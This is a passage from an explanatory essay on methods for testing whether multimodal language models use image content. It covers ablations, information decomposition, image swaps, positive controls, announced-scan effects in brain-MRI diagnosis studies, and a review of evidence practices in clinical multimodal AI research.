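The last line is the information lost by removing the image and keeping the text. It doesn't contain R, so the test cannot detect redundant information. Three cases show the consequences, each with a yes-or-no answer that carries one bit of information.

| Where the answer comes from | Bits lost without the image | Bits lost without the text |
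|---|---|---|
| Image and text each give it | 0 | 0 |
| Only the image gives it | 1 | 0 |
| It depends on whether image and text match | 1 | 1 |

Real tasks mix these cases, and removing each input in turn is then not enough to separate them. The tester can measure three quantities (the information from the image, from the text and from both) but needs to find four unknown parts. Subtracting the third line above from the second gives R − S, which is zero both when redundancy and synergy are absent and when they are present in equal amounts. Separating redundancy from synergy requires a further definition of what counts as unique information.

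Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, tested whether the distinction has practical value. They estimated the decomposition's four parts for each training example and gave more weight to examples where a model seemed able to combine image and text but rarely did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then scored 64.3% on the benchmark MMStar, compared with 63.0% when they chose examples by removing the image (95% interval for the difference 0.2 to 2.4 points). For Gemma3-12B, which relies heavily on text, the method scored 1.9 points below ordinary training. The decomposition therefore seems to add something to an ablation score, but the advantage is small and depends on the model.

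A tester can reduce redundancy by deleting the text that repeats what the image shows, as in the experiment that removed radiology reports from MedGemma's prompts. The tester can also make the text contradict the image, but this shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, not whether it uses the other source when they agree.

### Uninformative scans and positive controls

A model may also be right to give a scan little weight. Suppose a scan test is correct for 62% of depressed people and 62% of healthy ones, matching the highest accuracy in the earlier depression research, and its errors are unrelated to the written record. A positive result multiplies the odds of depression by 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and a negative result divides them by the same amount. If the record gives a probability of 0.90, the scan moves it to 0.94 or 0.85, and the label is the same either way. The scan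 can change the label only when the record alone gives a probability between 0.38 and 0.62. An ideal diagnostician would therefore keep most labels after an image swap, so the results would resemble those of a model that ignored the images.

Telling the two apart requires a positive control, a question in the same format that can only be answered from the image. The brain slices in Vu and Balloccu's study have coordinates and left and right labels printed on them, so a tester could ask for a coordinate. A correct answer would show that the image reaches the model and that the model can read it. It would not show that the model can judge brain tissue. Testing that would require scans with an obvious abnormality, such as a large tumour.

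*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) has questions suited to these controls. Six open models answered 40–69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it, so they can do the task when they have the image but can rarely answer from the text alone. By contrast, the medical text-only model scored 91.8% on the chest X-ray questions where the finding is always present, so a high score on those questions is no evidence of image use.

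Passing a positive control also doesn't establish how much a model uses the image. Lotfinia and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 10 points for the comparison with the text-only model. The 90% interval for Qwen3-VL-32B's advantage was 5.6 to 9.6 points, so it was significantly more accurate than the text-only model but still equivalent to it within the margin, and someone choosing a model for a clinic needs to know both.

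### Whether an announced scan is evidence of illness

Doctors don't order scans at random, so the announcement itself might tell a reader something about the patient. By Bayes' rule,

odds of illness after the announcement = odds before × P(announced | ill) / P(announced | healthy)

If 60% of ill people and 20% of healthy people had scans, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and learning that a person had a scan would raise their estimated chance of illness from 40% to 67%. A model that raised its estimate this much after reading that a scan was done would be making a sensible inference from the text, without seeing any scan.

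The inference fails in FOR2107 and OASIS-3, where the researchers scanned patients and controls alike, so the ratio is 1. But the prompt leaves out how the researchers recruited the cohort, so the model's shift could be a reasonable response to an incomplete description and still be wrong for these participants.

The effect seems too large for this to be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average probability of depression started near zero and rose by 0.458. Raising one person's probability from 5% to 50% requires multiplying the odds by 19, and brain scans are not a routine test for depression, so it is hard to see what would justify such a large increase.

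Vu and Balloccu's test of other sentences gives a second reason for doubt. They replaced the MRI phrase with each sentence and measured how this changed the average probability of depression that the same model assigned to a small group of depressed participants.

| Sentence | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| "Brain MRI findings are available." | +0.02 |
| "Diagnostic results are available." | +0.02 |
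| "Brain scans have been performed." | −0.01 |
| "A clinical diagnosis has been established." | −0.01 |
| "The patient has been assessed for a psychiatric disorder." | −0.11 |

A reader who treated the sentence as evidence should react most to the last two, and both lowered the probability. Vu and Balloccu conclude that announcing an available result is the trigger. But even the sentences that announce one barely changed the model's output, whereas the fMRI statement, which is just as short, reproduced almost all of the F1 gain on FOR2107. These results are hard to reconcile, and until someone explains the discrepancy, it isn't clear which feature of the original phrase matters.

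Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that every participant had a scan, whether ill or healthy, would directly test whether the model is reasoning from who gets scanned. If it is, it should stop shifting its answers.

### False premises as unusual inputs

A prompt that mentions a scan usually includes one. A model may behave oddly when the scan is missing, and that behaviour may not carry over to normal prompts.

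A model's reaction depends heavily on whether the image is removed, obscured or replaced, so a test that uses only one of these conditions does not show how the model behaves without visual evidence in general. *Seeing without Looking* offered models an explicit "unknown" option. Gemma-12B never chose it when there was no image but chose it for 78% of questions when the image was very noisy. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 0% and 81%. In the chest X-ray audit, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of questions about findings when it had no image and to none when it was given noise or a picture of a cat instead.

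Madaan and colleagues prefer shuffled images because of this problem. They point out that shuffling breaks only the link between images and questions and leaves the overall distribution of each unchanged. The individual pairs can still be strange, as when a question about the Earth's layers comes with a diagram of a brain.

The objection is weaker when the false premise is itself the concern, as when an upload fails. It is stronger when someone uses the claim effect to explain a score obtained with real scans, because doing so requires assuming that the announcement has the same effect whether or not a scan is present. The missing cell of the grid would test that assumption.

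### Cases hidden by an average

A small average effect can come from slight dependence on the image in every case or strong dependence in a few. *SurgCheck* (2026), a benchmark of questions about surgery, has examples of both strong and slight dependence. After training on the task, a model scored 79.4 on questions about the surgeon's action with images and 72.6 without them. On questions that require tracing anatomical relations, it scored 20.3 with images and less suggestive wording, and 11.1 without images. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it also changes the wording of the questions.

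*SurgCheck* describes the first result as causal evidence that linguistic shortcuts let models bypass visual reasoning. The result shows that the text was enough for most of those answers. It does not show whether the model bypassed the image when it had one, which an image swap would test.

An average can hide differences between types of question or medical findings. Madaan and colleagues found that models given only the text did little better than chance on the scene benchmark ADE overall, but did well on its questions about relative location. In the chest X-ray audit, blacking out the marked region changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers overall, but 34.5% for pneumonia, 3.0% for an enlarged heart and none for atelectasis. Saying simply that this model "uses the image" or "ignores the image" would be wrong for some of these findings.

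### What the revised brain-scan paper concedes

The second version of Vu and Balloccu's paper concluded that the gains "reflect image presence rather than content". The latest version describes the pattern as "consistent with" limited use of image content, and states that a change in behaviour "does not by itself demonstrate" that a model has integrated the evidence.

In the older wording, the paper claims that the presence of an image matters and that its content doesn't. The image swap cannot establish the second claim, because the models may have used the brain volumes still in the text or rightly given an uninformative scan little weight. The phrase "consistent with" allows for these explanations, which fit the same scores. The revised paper also treats the swap only as a broad control for the presence of an image.

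The OASIS-3 results give a more specific reason for the retreat. When the prompt contained the MRI phrase but not the volumes, adding the scan raised F1 in seven of the twelve models. GLM-4.6V-Flash's F1 rose from 0.465 to 0.705, and its accuracy from 73.0% to 82.5%. Its precision and recall imply that it found about 279 people with cognitive decline instead of 157, while its false alarms fell from about 31 to 26. Lowering the threshold alone can't reduce false alarms, so the model separated the groups better with the scan.

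Adding the scan to the phrase raised d′ from 1.3 to 2.1, but what the scan depicts may or may not be the reason. With the volumes in the prompt, the same model separated the groups about equally well with the scan and with an unrelated picture (d′ was about 1.7 in both cases). Settling this would require a condition with the phrase, an unrelated picture and no volumes, which the study lacks. Vu and Balloccu therefore write that the swap does not establish that all the OASIS-3 gains come from the preamble.

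The revision does not change the claim effect, because the comparison behind it uses no image. The paper's limitations section goes too far in citing the swap as proof that the effect occurs in all twelve models. Both sides of the swap contain the MRI phrase, so the comparison can't measure the phrase's effect.

### Scope of the results and common practice

The brain-scan study used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, two binary tasks and one main MRI phrase. This is enough to prove that an announcement can change a diagnosis, since that requires only one clear case. Estimating how often this happens in VLMs generally would take a broader sample of models, tasks and phrases.

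The follow-up tests are narrower still. After the first two models, Vu and Balloccu tried the fMRI and weather preambles on InternVL3.5-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B, which they chose because both had improved with the MRI phrase. The fMRI preamble raised F1 by 0.036 to 0.249 across all four model-cohort combinations. The weather preamble also had some effect, raising GLM-4.1V-9B's score on OASIS-3 by 0.061.

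Most clinical research on multimodal models doesn't address these questions. In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng (2026) examined 177 studies that compared a multimodal model with one using fewer data sources. Feng checked whether each study had trained a separate model on each source and tested them all on the same people. In an older group of 81 studies, 69.1% had done so, compared with an estimated 46.0% of studies from 2025 and 2026.

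Leaving out a single-source model can make a new data source look more valuable than it is. In 78 studies that included all the single-source models, the multimodal model's area under the ROC curve was on average 0.046 higher than that of the best single-source model. If the researchers had left out that best model, the average gain would have appeared to be 0.108.

| Practice | Older studies (%) | 2025–2026 studies, estimate (%) |
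|---|---|---|
| Separate model for every data source | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| Uncertainty reported for the gain | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| Trained model tested with a whole input missing | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Predictions made prospectively | 0 | 0 |
| Claim of potential clinical usefulness or better care | 84.0 | 87.7 |

Only seven of the 177 studies used a foundation model or large language model. Most of the others would have no prompt in which to place a false statement, so they can't be faulted for lacking such a control. The comparisons that Feng counted, like the question-only baselines of 2015, measure what a data source adds rather than how one trained model uses it. A hospital deciding whether to pay for scans needs to know what they add, but a developer can't use that to explain why a model gave its answer.

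### Which conclusions each result permits

The table assumes that the changes exceed those from repeating the same prompt, and that "unchanged" means within a margin set in advance.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A false announcement changes answers more than a null preamble does | The announcement is enough to change the output | Whether the model uses an image when it has one |
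| The score is unchanged when the image is removed | The remaining text is enough for that score | Whether the model used the image for information that the text repeats |
| Individual answers are unchanged when the image is swapped | The model's answers do not depend on the differences between these images | Whether the images were informative, and whether other text in the prompt masked their effect |
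| Answers change equally often whether or not the swapped image has the same label | The answers depend on some feature of the image | Whether the model can detect the relevant finding at all |
| Answers change more often when the swapped image has the opposite label | The model uses features associated with the label | Whether it uses the finding itself or something that accompanies it |
| The model passes a positive control, but a swap in the main task leaves its answers unchanged | It can read such images, and these ones did not decide its answers | Whether giving them so little weight was a mistake |
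| The model fails the positive control | The setup has not shown that the model can read the image | Whether the fault lies in the model, the picture or the software |
| A false announcement changes answers, and they also follow the label of a swapped image | The model responds to both the claim and the image | How the two combine, unless the tester also supplies images without announcing them |
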